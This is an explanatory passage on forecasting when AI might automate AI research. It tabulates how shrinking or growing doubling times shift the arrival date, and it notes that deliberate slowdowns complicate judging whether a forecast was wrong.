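AI that speeds up research can make the next, more capable AI arrive sooner, whereas a lead in the polls may attract donors and volunteers but can't bring election day forward. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

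The date depends heavily on the size of the feedback. Suppose a target is five doublings away and the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Wait for five doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% longer | 30 months |
| The same | 20 months |
| 10% shorter | 16 months |
| 30% shorter | 11 months |

The first and last rows use rates from the group's own work. In the calculation behind *AI 2027*, once AI had automated coding, each doubling of its boost to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the December 2025 model, the median was for each doubling to take 20% more time than the last if only AI's research judgement improved. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the slope and how it is changing from the same short record. Shrinking the slope toward its old value makes the forecast too late if the feedback is real, while extending the apparent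 acceleration makes it too early if that acceleration is noise.

Companies and governments can also delay the event deliberately. Until August, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for such delays, and its forecasters had made different assumptions. The group now assumes in its dates that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

In November the group urged companies to pause or substantially slow down. If they do, the forecast's condition will not have been met, so the absence of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 won't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Scoring it would require estimating when the milestone would have arrived without the slowdown.
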